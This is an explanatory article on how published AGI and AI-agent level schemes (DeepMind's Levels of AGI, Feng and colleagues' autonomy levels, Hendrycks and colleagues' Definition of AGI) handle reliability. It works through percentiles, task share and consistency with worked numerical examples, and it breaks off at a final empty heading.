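# Reliability requirements in published definitions of AGI levels and AI agent levels

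## What a level definition must say before anyone can test it

A level scheme is a published, ordered set of named or numbered levels of AI capability or autonomy. Similar scales predate modern AI and, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for the remote operation of undersea equipment. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, publishes a better-known scale, the J3016 levels of driving automation.

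Researchers have built similar ladders for AI agents (programs that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web or running code) and for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which rank a system against adults who have the skill in question. OpenAI's ladder has five stages, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Like the SAE levels, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts systems by how a person and a machine share the work, using five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

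Several kinds of people use these scales. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI's executives and senior leaders drew up the company's stages and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a scale for AI language ability that runs from rudimentary to sophisticated. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of Anthropic's AI research its own models perform. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that Anthropic rated this work on a scale from AL0 to AL5 devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, and that its model Claude "leads" 26% of it. The TrustX framework uses Feng and colleagues' five levels, with stricter governance at the higher ones.

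If a company uses an agent's level to decide how closely to supervise it, two testers who interpret the level differently will put the same agent under different controls. Testers can easily disagree about reliability, because "can draft a contract" fits a system that succeeds once in ten attempts as well as one that never fails. The word "agent" is also ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, so a program that calls a tool and a program that pursues a goal over many steps may both be called agents.

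### Capability levels and autonomy levels

A capability level describes what a system can do. An autonomy level describes how a system and its user divide the work and the supervision. Morris and colleagues define separate levels for each, though people often conflate the two because they find it easier to leave a capable system unsupervised. In their account, greater capability makes more autonomous use possible, and designers and users choose how much they want. Their example is that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a driving instructor or licence examiner may still want a car with no automation.

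Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker agent can have high autonomy if its tasks are simple and well scoped. They describe one that works through sums in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. The two papers use "consultant" differently. On the DeepMind autonomy ladder it is the AI, which a person calls on for help, and on Feng and colleagues' ladder it is the user, whom the agent asks for advice.

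The distinction matters for reliability because a capability level implies some bar for performance, however vague, while an autonomy level need not. An agent that runs unsupervised and fails nine times in ten still fits a level defined as one where the user can only watch. Feng and colleagues address this in the test they sketch for assigning levels. A tester first runs the agent alone, and if it reaches a success threshold T on all the main tasks, it gets the highest level. Otherwise, the user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches T, and the kind of help it needed determines its level.

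### Four quantities

A reliability requirement is any condition in a definition on how often or how consistently a system must succeed. It can fix four quantities.

The *success rate* is the share of attempts at a task that a system completes correctly. A system that files ten expense reports and gets eight right has a measured success rate of 80%.

A system's *percentile* is the share of a human reference group that it performs at least as well as. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, describes how to get one. The tester gives a large sample of people the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and then places the system along the distribution of human scores. Burnell and colleagues count only the people the system outperforms, leaving out those who tie with it. If 60 of 100 adults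 always succeed at an easy task, a system that also always succeeds outperforms 40 of them and does at least as well as all 100.

A percentile means little unless the reference group is named. Morris and colleagues would judge English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a much wider group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult instead of ranking them against a group. It gives each system a single score, such as 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which is neither a success rate nor a percentile.

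The *task share* is the fraction of tasks in a test on which the system must reach the required performance, such as nine in ten.

*Consistency* is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task give the same outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by running an agent several times on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, because the measure concerns only predictability. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, accordingly separates cases where a system repeatedly gives the right verdict from those where it repeatedly gives the same wrong one.

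Specifying one of these quantities generally doesn't determine the others. Suppose a system proofreads a page without missing an error on 70% of attempts. If 90 of 100 professional proofreaders do better, the system is at the 10th percentile. If only five of 100 adults from the general population do better, the same system is at the 95th. A percentile rank doesn't determine a success rate either. If the median expert succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts, a system at the 50th percentile may fail 19 times in 20.

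Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in consistency and in the share of tasks on which they meet a required success rate. Suppose two systems each average 75% over 20 tasks. The even system succeeds on 75% of attempts at every task, while the patchy system always succeeds on 15 tasks and always fails on the other five. If the required success rate is 70%, the even system meets it on all 20 tasks and the patchy system on 15. If the requirement rises to 80%, the even system meets it on none, while the patchy system still meets it on 15. On Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, the even system scores 0.25 and the patchy system 1. Ranking both against people by average score would put them at the same percentile, so a percentile doesn't show how consistent a system is either. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably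 on certain tasks from one that fails equally often at random.

A level definition must state both a percentile and the share of tasks on which a system must reach it. For example, in a test of ten office tasks, one system might score at the 99th percentile on six and the 1st on four, while another scores at the 55th on all ten. If a definition requires "at least the 50th percentile" and gives no task share, the second system clearly meets it. Readers could disagree about the first, because the definition doesn't state whether six tasks are enough or all ten are required.

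A test that allows one attempt per task cannot distinguish task share (how many of the tasks a system can solve) from consistency (how reliably it solves each one). Suppose such a test requires a system to solve 80 of 100 tasks. A system that always solves the same 80 passes. A system with an 80% chance on every task will also solve about 80, but a different set each time, and it passes or narrowly fails depending on luck. Over ten attempts at each task, the first system solves 80 tasks every time, while the second solves only about 11 every time, because 0.8^10 is about 0.11.

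The four quantities are linked at the top of the scale. A system with a 100% average succeeds on every attempt at every task, so it is perfectly consistent and no human can outrank it. Below 100%, a definition has to address each quantity separately.

### Stated, named and unstated

A tester could directly apply a requirement that a system succeed in at least nine out of ten attempts on each of at least 90 tasks in a given set of 100. This requirement specifies a success rate, a share of tasks and a minimum level of consistency, and it needs no reference group. Published definitions seldom take this form, and three labels help to sort what they contain instead.

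A quantity counts as *stated* if the document gives a number or a rule that a tester can apply without asking the authors what they meant. Google DeepMind's percentiles count. So does the task share in Feng and colleagues' test, because "all main tasks" is a usable rule. A number counts only if the authors adopt it, not if they offer it as an illustration.

A quantity counts as *named* if the document refers to it in words only. Morris and colleagues quote an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote of an intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Nobody could use this phrase to decide whether a system that succeeds on 85% of attempts is reliable enough. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an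 expert level". This names a task share and a rank but gives no figure for either. Feng and colleagues' threshold T belongs here too, because it stands for a success rate but they give it no value.

A quantity counts as *unstated* if the document does not mention it. In Raj's account of Epoch AI's level AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, and the AI does most of the task itself. The success rate is unstated, since "most" describes how much of a task the AI does, not how often it succeeds.

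The labels apply to individual quantities, so one document can receive several. Morris and colleagues state a percentile but only name a task share, which they give as "most". Calling a whole scheme precise or vague would hide this difference.

### An imaginary agent

One hypothetical agent can serve as a test case for every scheme. It attempts 100 tasks, and its true success rate varies from task to task.

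| Tasks | Agent | Median skilled adult | Adult at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 70% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 0% | 70% | 95% |
| Average over all 100 | 75% | 70% | 95% |

The agent's average is 75 in 100, from 60 certain successes plus half of the other 30. Its consistency on Rabanser and colleagues' measure is 0.70, because the 60 tasks it always completes and the 10 it always fails each count 1, while the 30 it completes half the time count 0. The human columns use uniform figures to keep the comparison simple, although real adults find some tasks harder than others. The table assigns no level because the level depends on which of these numbers a definition uses.

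Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, sort tasks into the same three groups, those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. They ran one strong agent, Agent S3 with GPT-5 as its model, ten times on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% on all ten runs. So it solved roughly 42% on only some runs, a much larger share than the imaginary agent's, and roughly 22% on none.

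The imaginary agent's true success rates are known, but a tester can only estimate a real agent's from a limited number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues list the randomness of generative systems among the main sources of uncertainty in a result. If a tester ran the imaginary agent once on all 100 tasks, it would solve between 70 and 80 of them about 19 times in 20. Even with three attempts per task, the tester would misclassify some tasks. On each of the 30 coin-flip tasks, the agent has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding all three times and the same chance of failing all three, so it would solve about four of those tasks every time and about four not at all. The tester would report roughly 64 tasks that the agent always completes and 14 that it never does, when the true figures are 60 and 10.

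## Percentile ranks in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues put a number on only one of the four quantities, the percentile. They rate a system on two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Performance is how well it does a given task compared with people, and it has six levels:

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI involved, as with a calculator |
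| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans |

Each level applies both to narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and to general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues class the grammar checker Grammarly as an Expert narrow system, the Go program AlphaGo as Exceptional, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman. In September 2023 they judged chatbots such as ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks. They rated these chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall because a general system gets the level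 it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They also call all these ratings approximate and propose no benchmark, so the ratings are estimates rather than measured ranks.

The 2023 version of *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets the same standards but calls Level 4 "Virtuoso". In April 2025, another Google DeepMind team renamed it "Exceptional" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) because they thought that word described the level better. Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their September 2025 revision.

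For every level above Emerging, *Levels of AGI* measures percentiles against "a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill". It doesn't specify how much skill a person needs to qualify, how large the sample should be or where its members should come from. At Level 5 (Superhuman), the comparison group widens to all humans, which makes little difference if the best performers all have the skill. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses "superhuman" more loosely, for performance above the human average as well as above the human best.

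Level 1 (Emerging) has no percentile threshold. A translation system that outperforms 45% of skilled translators is far better than somebody who doesn't know the language, but it misses Level 2. It therefore counts as Emerging by default, as does a system that can barely translate a menu.

### From a percentile to a success rate

To convert a percentile into a success rate, a tester needs to know how often the people in the reference group succeed. Suppose 100 skilled adults each attempt a task many times, and the tester ranks them from lowest success rate to highest. A Competent system must match the 50th person, and an Expert system the 90th. More generally, if F(r) is the share of skilled adults whose success rate is r or lower, a level set at the kth percentile requires the smallest r for which F(r) is at least k/100.

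The result depends on the task. The table below shows two invented tasks, a routine one (copying figures from an invoice) and a hard one (finding the cause of a rare software fault within an hour).

| Level | Required success rate, copying an invoice | Required success rate, finding a rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Competent (50th percentile) | 98% | 10% |
| Expert (90th percentile) | 99.5% | 40% |
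| Exceptional (99th percentile) | 99.9% | 70% |

A Competent system may fail 2 times in 100 when copying invoices and 90 times in 100 when finding faults. An Exceptional fault-finder succeeds on 70% of attempts, so it fails 15 times as often as a Competent invoice-copier. A system that copies invoices correctly on 97% of attempts is not Competent, although most people would call it more reliable than the Exceptional fault-finder. Someone who needs a system that fails at most once in 20 attempts can't tell from its level whether to use it.

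Published human scores vary in the same way. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, report that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a human score of 92% for GAIA, a test of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. An AI system that scored 85% on both would beat the average expert on GPQA Diamond but fall short of the human score on GAIA. These scores are averages over many questions, not medians over repeated attempts, so they show only roughly what the 50th percentile would require.

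The human score is sometimes assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* assumes that people score 100% on TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, because they can routinely do the tasks. If a tester used that score as the median, only a system that never failed would be rated Competent. Office workers make mistakes, so a measured median would probably be lower and the requirement easier to meet.

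The required success rate also depends on which tools the people in the comparison group may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the group should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they would prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. If the group could use software that raised the median proofreader's success rate from 70% to 95%, the rate required of a Competent proofreading system would also rise to 95%, even though the definition had not changed.

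The conversion doesn't work on a pass/fail task that everyone tries once, because the system's rank can take only two values. If 70 of 100 skilled adults pass, a system that passes has done at least as well as all 100 and ranks at the 100th percentile. A system that fails has done at least as well as the 30 who failed and ranks at the 30th. No system can rank at the 50th or the 90th. A system that would succeed only once in ten tries gets the top rank if it happens to pass on this one.

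Counting only the people whom the system outperforms gives it a rank of 30 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Under this method, even a system that passes can't be Competent, because 70 people also passed. The Competent standard, "at least the 50th percentile", doesn't specify how to count ties. The standard for Level 5, Superhuman, does, because it requires a system to outperform everyone. No system can therefore be Superhuman at a task that some person always gets right, unless the score also includes something like speed or quality.

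### One exam score, three ranks

The choice of reference group matters as much as the conversion. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which it released in 2023, scored at the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for prospective lawyers in the United States. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that rank to a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. According to Tech Brew (2024), that group seemed to consist largely of people who had failed in July and were retaking it, and who score well below test-takers in general.

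| Reference group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays | Level on DeepMind's ladder, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | near the 90th | | at or just below Expert |
| July test-takers | 69th | about the 48th | Competent |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th | below Competent |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. Martínez estimated that the model scored slightly below the median of people who passed, who are lawyers or about to become lawyers, and far below it on the essays.

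It isn't obvious which row fits "adults who possess the relevant skill", since somebody who studied law for three years and narrowly failed the bar exam has some legal skill. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommended first-time test-takers as the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim was to compare the model with an actual lawyer. Tech Brew also mentions the claim that GPT-4's score was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. That claim needs no reference group, because a pass mark is a fixed score.

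### Reliability in words

Morris and colleagues mention reliability in their prose but not in the ladder. They credit Marcus's definition of AGI with covering performance because it includes reliability, which suggests that they see reliability as part of performance. They make a similar point in response to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is "not reliably correct", its generality is "not yet sufficiently performant".

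This looks like a reliability requirement, but *Levels of AGI* doesn't say how often a model must be right to be reliably correct. It uses the point to argue that a definition of AGI must cover performance as well as generality, and then measures performance by rank. On the invented fault-finding task, a system that is right on 10% of attempts is rated Competent, though few people would call it reliably correct.

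The second example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. "Levels of AGI" rates it as Expert but not Exceptional, because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. These failures may simply lower its rank, since an illustrator at the 99th percentile seldom draws six fingers. Or a system with known failure modes may not qualify as Exceptional whatever its rank. The second interpretation would add a reliability requirement to the levels, but nothing in the definition of Level 4 supports it, so the first is more plausible. On the first interpretation, the effect of the failures depends on how a tester scores them. An image generator that makes nine superb pictures and one ruined one will rank high if the tester compares its typical picture with people's typical pictures, and lower if the tester averages all ten or compares the worst ones.

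The same example also departs from the paper's own reference group. Levels of AGI rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than "most people are able to draw", but the Expert standard is the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Most people can't draw well, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how DALL-E 2 compares with trained illustrators. Levels of AGI adds that in practice the system may be only Competent, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work. Its level therefore also depends on who is using it.

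The third remark in "Levels of AGI" is that reaching Expert AGI likely eases some risks of the lower levels, "such as the risk of incorrect task execution". This is a prediction about Expert systems, not a condition for becoming one. If an employer replaces a median worker with a system that matches the 90th percentile, the work will usually contain fewer errors, but errors won't necessarily be rare. On the fault-finding task, an Expert system fails six times in ten. If it is cheap enough to run on a thousand faults where people attempted only a hundred, the total number of failures will go up.

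The 2023 version of "Levels of AGI" comes closer to a requirement in a footnote. It suggests that fully self-driving cars may in practice have to reach the Superhuman standard before the public accepts them as safe, even though Level 4 might arguably describe them, and presents this as a sign that context matters. The footnote concerns how good a system must be for a particular use, which the levels themselves don't specify. The September 2025 revision drops the footnote and says only that such cars would likely be at Level 4 or 5.

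None of these passages gives a tester a number or a rule. Levels of AGI therefore names reliability but leaves the success rate unstated.

### Exceptional AGI and the risk of mistakes

Shah and colleagues use the levels to describe the systems that their safety plan is meant to handle. They assume Exceptional AGI, which they define as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call this choice illustrative, because different harms require different capabilities and no single level marks the point where danger begins.

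Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" allows for errors by systems at the Exceptional AGI level (Level 4). It lists mistakes as one of four areas of risk, along with misuse, misalignment and structural risks (harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems). It defines a mistake as harm that a system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and might overload it and cause a power cut.

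Shah and colleagues then leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They still list four ways to reduce the risk: making systems more capable, avoiding AI where the stakes are extreme, checking the safety of its actions before they take effect, and deploying it in stages. The first agrees with Morris and colleagues' remark about Expert AGI. The other three would be unnecessary if a 99th-percentile rank guaranteed dependable work.

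Their argument also covers only harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. It does not cover a system that enters the wrong figure on one invoice in 50, although that may be a problem for the company that relies on it.

### The 2026 cognitive framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework by Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and her co-authors on Levels of AGI, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg. The framework builds on Levels of AGI but measures different things. It divides thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and proposes a battery of tests for each. Burnell and colleagues would report a system's results as a profile across the ten faculties, and would consider a profile strongest when the system ranks high on all of them.

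Burnell and colleagues say they chose their wider reference group, adults with at least an upper secondary education, as a compromise between capturing the full range of human ability and predicting how systems will do in real situations. Those situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and adult life.

Changing the comparison group can matter a lot for coding, which the framework covers under both generation and problem solving. Suppose a test has 20 programming problems. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, 950 can't program and solve none. The other 50 are programmers, who solve a median of 14. An AI system that solves six outscores all 950 non-programmers and five of the programmers.

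| | Programmers only (skilled adults) | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| People the system outperforms | 5 of 50 | 955 of 1,000 |
| Percentile | 10th | 95th |
| Success rate needed to reach the 50th percentile | 70% | 5% |

The system is well short of Competent when compared with skilled adults, but it does better than 95% of the representative sample while failing 14 of the 20 problems. It needs to solve only one problem to outperform half of that sample, because most people solve none. The choice of comparison group would make almost no difference on a task such as understanding a short news story, since nearly everybody in the representative sample can read one.

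In practice the framework would rank a system on a whole faculty rather than on coding alone. Burnell and colleagues combine the tasks within a faculty into one score, either by adding up the results or by using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. A percentile for a faculty is even harder to turn into a success rate, because a system can make up for a task it always fails with others it does very well.

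Their account of the top of the scale is more cautious than the Superhuman standard. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do. They also considered a stricter test, matching the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Level 5 of the older ladder has the same problem, because a system must beat the best human performer, who is unlikely to be in a tester's sample.

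Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system end to end on the important work it will do before deploying it in a particular setting, and they don't offer the profile as evidence that a system is ready for use. They treat response speed as a separate measurement, noting that a self-driving car's reliability depends partly on how quickly it spots a hazard. They also want separate tests of how a system tends to behave, such as its willingness to take risks, because this affects how safe and reliable it is. They set no pass mark for any of these tests, so whoever deploys the system has to choose an acceptable failure rate.

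The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. According to the paper, existing benchmarks are insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced the framework together with a hackathon to build the tests on Kaggle, a data science competition site.

### For and against ranking

The main argument for percentiles is that they adjust to the difficulty of each task, so nobody has to decide in advance how often a system should succeed. A fixed target would be too high for some tasks and too low for others. If a level required 90% on everything, the average expert would fail on GPQA Diamond, where experts get about 70%. On the invoice task, a system could meet the same target while making five times as many errors as the median clerk. Percentiles also work for essays, pictures and chess, where a count of successes would leave out most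 of what matters.

A rank also helps an employer or a regulator judge whether a system does a job as well as the people who do it now. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, describes human expert performance as often the most informative baseline in that field.

The main objection comes from Romero and colleagues, who accept people as a reference but argue that claims of "human level" depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, which is often whoever was easy to recruit, such as students, collaborators or online workers. GPT-4's three ranks on the bar exam support this argument. They also note that a human baseline loses its value when a test becomes too easy and researchers replace it with a harder one, which requires recruiting and testing people again.

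Measuring high percentiles also requires large samples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that small samples give noisy baselines and asks testers to report the participating experts' field and their education or experience. If a tester compares a system at the 90th percentile with 20 skilled adults, the system has about a one in eight chance of outperforming all of them (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12) and appearing Superhuman. Distinguishing Expert from Exceptional takes hundreds of skilled people, since only about one in a hundred performs above the 99th percentile, and a tester may not find that many for a specialised skill.

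Romero and colleagues propose rating the difficulty of questions instead of ranking systems. They estimate the share of the world's population, p, that could answer a question correctly, and set its difficulty at −log_B(p), where they fit the base B to human test data. With a base of 10, a question that 5% of people can answer has a difficulty of about 1.3, and one that only one person in 1,000 can answer has a difficulty of 3. Equal steps on this scale represent equal ratios in the share of people who succeed, unlike equal steps in percentile.

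This makes different tests easier to compare, but the reference group's results are partly a language model's estimates. Nobody has given these questions to a worldwide sample, so Romero and colleagues start from the results of school tests such as PISA and ask the model to estimate how everyone else would do. A level scheme built on their scale would also still need a success rate. For example, it would have to specify whether a system reaches Level 3 by answering questions of difficulty 3 correctly nine times in ten or once in ten.

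## Most tasks, every task or an average

A percentile ranks a system on one task. A general system does better on some tasks than on others, so a definition that gives it a single level needs a rule for combining the results. The rule can require the system to reach the standard on a certain number of tasks, to reach it on every task, or only to have an average score that meets it.

Morris and colleagues count tasks but "hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks" that a system must pass to earn a general rating. They mention a 90% rule only as an example and leave the exact share as an open research question. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%. They argue that a system with broad but imperfect abilities would still have a large impact, and that individual people are generally intelligent without performing consistently on every possible task.

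### Conflicting hints

Other passages in the same paper suggest different answers. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". In the sentence just before their refusal, Morris and colleagues write that a system can be assumed to have a level, for practical purposes, if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark. In ordinary English, both phrases could mean 51 tasks out of 100, which nobody would call a very high percentage.

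Their rule for excluding a system is stricter still. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by identifying "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Taken literally, this comes close to requiring a system to do every ordinary task. For example, a system that passes 95 tasks out of 100 but can't keep a calendar without double-booking people would pass a 90% rule. The exclusion rule would still deny it the level, because people can typically keep a calendar.

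Morris and colleagues partly reconcile the two by arguing that after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. That is reasonable for a system that can't read a dead language, but it doesn't resolve the calendar example. "Adequately" also has no set success rate, so if the median adult succeeds at a task 70% of the time, one tester could accept 50% as adequate and another could reject it.

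They also ask whether some tasks should be required, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Knowing when to ask for help matters for reliability because a system that recognises its limits can hand a task back instead of getting it wrong. A simple count of tasks gives this ability no more weight than any other.

### The share depends on the list

A required share of tasks means little until testers agree on the list. Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general system could do, and they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. Suppose a system passes 90 tasks out of 100, and testers then add 20 harder ones, of which it passes five. Its share drops from 90% to 79%, although the system hasn't changed.

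Testers can also change the share of tasks a system passes by dividing the work differently. If a system passes 90 of 100 tasks, and a tester splits one it failed, "prepare the annual accounts", into ten smaller tasks that it also fails, the system now passes 90 of 109 tasks, or 83%. If a definition required 90% of tasks without fixing the list, the result would depend partly on who wrote the list.

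### Three verdicts on one agent

An imaginary agent always succeeds on 60 tasks, succeeds half the time on 30 and always fails on 10, while the median skilled adult succeeds 70% of the time on each task. The agent's level on DeepMind's scale of AGI levels depends on how a tester combines these results.

| Rule | The agent's result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the tasks must reach the standard | 60 tasks reach the 90th percentile | Expert |
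| The average score must reach the standard | 75%, against 70% for the median and 95% for the 90th percentile | Competent |
| At least 90% of the tasks must reach the standard | 60 tasks reach the median | Below Competent |

Every row uses the same agent, reference group and percentiles. Expert may be too low a rating for the top row, because nobody can do better than a system that never fails. If ties count in the agent's favour, it also reaches the 99th percentile on those 60 tasks and is Exceptional.

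This agent's 60 perfect tasks meet the bars for both Competent and Expert, and its other 40 meet neither. If the share of tasks that must meet a level's bar is 60% or less, the agent is Expert, and if the share is higher, it is below Competent. Only averaging rates it Competent, which doesn't describe its performance on any single task.

Which verdict is most useful depends on how someone plans to use the agent. "Expert" would be a fair description for an office manager who knows which 60 tasks it can do and could keep the other 40. The rating would mislead her if she had to hand over all 100 without checking, because she should expect about 25 to come back wrong.

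Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI model's documentation, such as the model card its developer publishes, should describe the mixture of levels the model reaches on different tasks. For the imaginary agent, the card would show 60 tasks at Expert or above and 40 below Competent.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses an average. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

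At 100%, an average is the same as an every-task rule, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach it. Below that, a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information, and would then be impaired by a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the ten domain scores alongside the total. They give GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for memory storage.

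The total is a weak measure of reliability in the everyday sense. Avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) is worth 4 points out of 100. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on this because they hallucinate frequently. A system that hallucinated as often but was perfect in every other respect would score 96%.

The scoring rule specifies only one of the four quantities, the task share, and only for the top score of 100%, which a system gets by solving all the tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, not simply somebody with a degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

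The scoring rule also sets no general success rate at which a system counts as having solved a task. Appendices describe more detailed tests for each domain, and graders judge the results. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different people may give different scores. They usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest rephrasing questions in case a system has seen them in training. These precautions help prevent false passes, but two careful graders could still disagree about whether a system passes if it gets a kind of question right four times in five.

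### Unequal weights

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim that every ability matters equally. He compares a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage with one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Equal weights give both systems 9 points for these domains. Reynolds thinks the first system has the more serious problem, because it can't learn from experience if it retains nothing, while a slow system still can.

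Reynolds bases his argument on an idea from the philosophy of science. A "homeostatic property cluster" is a set of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as reproduction and shared ancestry do for the traits of a species. Reynolds thinks that general intelligence is such a cluster, and that an evaluation should therefore give more weight to the abilities that hold the cluster together.

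He sets each domain's weight by combining two estimates of its importance. The first is how strongly the ability correlates with general intelligence in human test results, and the second is a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. He gives the human data 60% to 90% of the influence and wants testers to report how the score changes across that range. The table applies his illustrative weights to GPT-5's published scores.

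| Domain | GPT-5's points out of 10 | Reynolds's weight | GPT-5's points with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 13 | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 13 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 7 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 7 | 0.0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 8 | 4.8 |
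| Speed | 3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 57 | 100 | 63.9 |

The new weights raise GPT-5's score by about 7 points, even though Reynolds's main complaint about the old ones is that they penalize missing memory too little. Memory storage now counts for 7 points instead of 10, so a system with no memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 93% instead of 90%. Storage counts for less partly because Reynolds separates it from retrieval, while the human theory treats the two as a single ability. He calls the weights a starting point and asks testers to publish the equal-weight score as well.

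In any weighted sum, a system can make up for a zero in one domain with high scores in others, unless that domain's weight dominates the total. If a missing ability should rule a system out, the definition needs a minimum score for that ability.

Reynolds's objection to one-off testing is stronger. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems 24 hours later, and asks which score belongs in the evaluation. He proposes retesting systems after delays and under changed conditions, and one of his measures is the correlation between a system's ten scores before and after the change. The correlation would fall if the system's relative strengths and weaknesses changed, but it would stay perfect if every score halved, so a tester would need to report the scores as well.

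### All ten faculties

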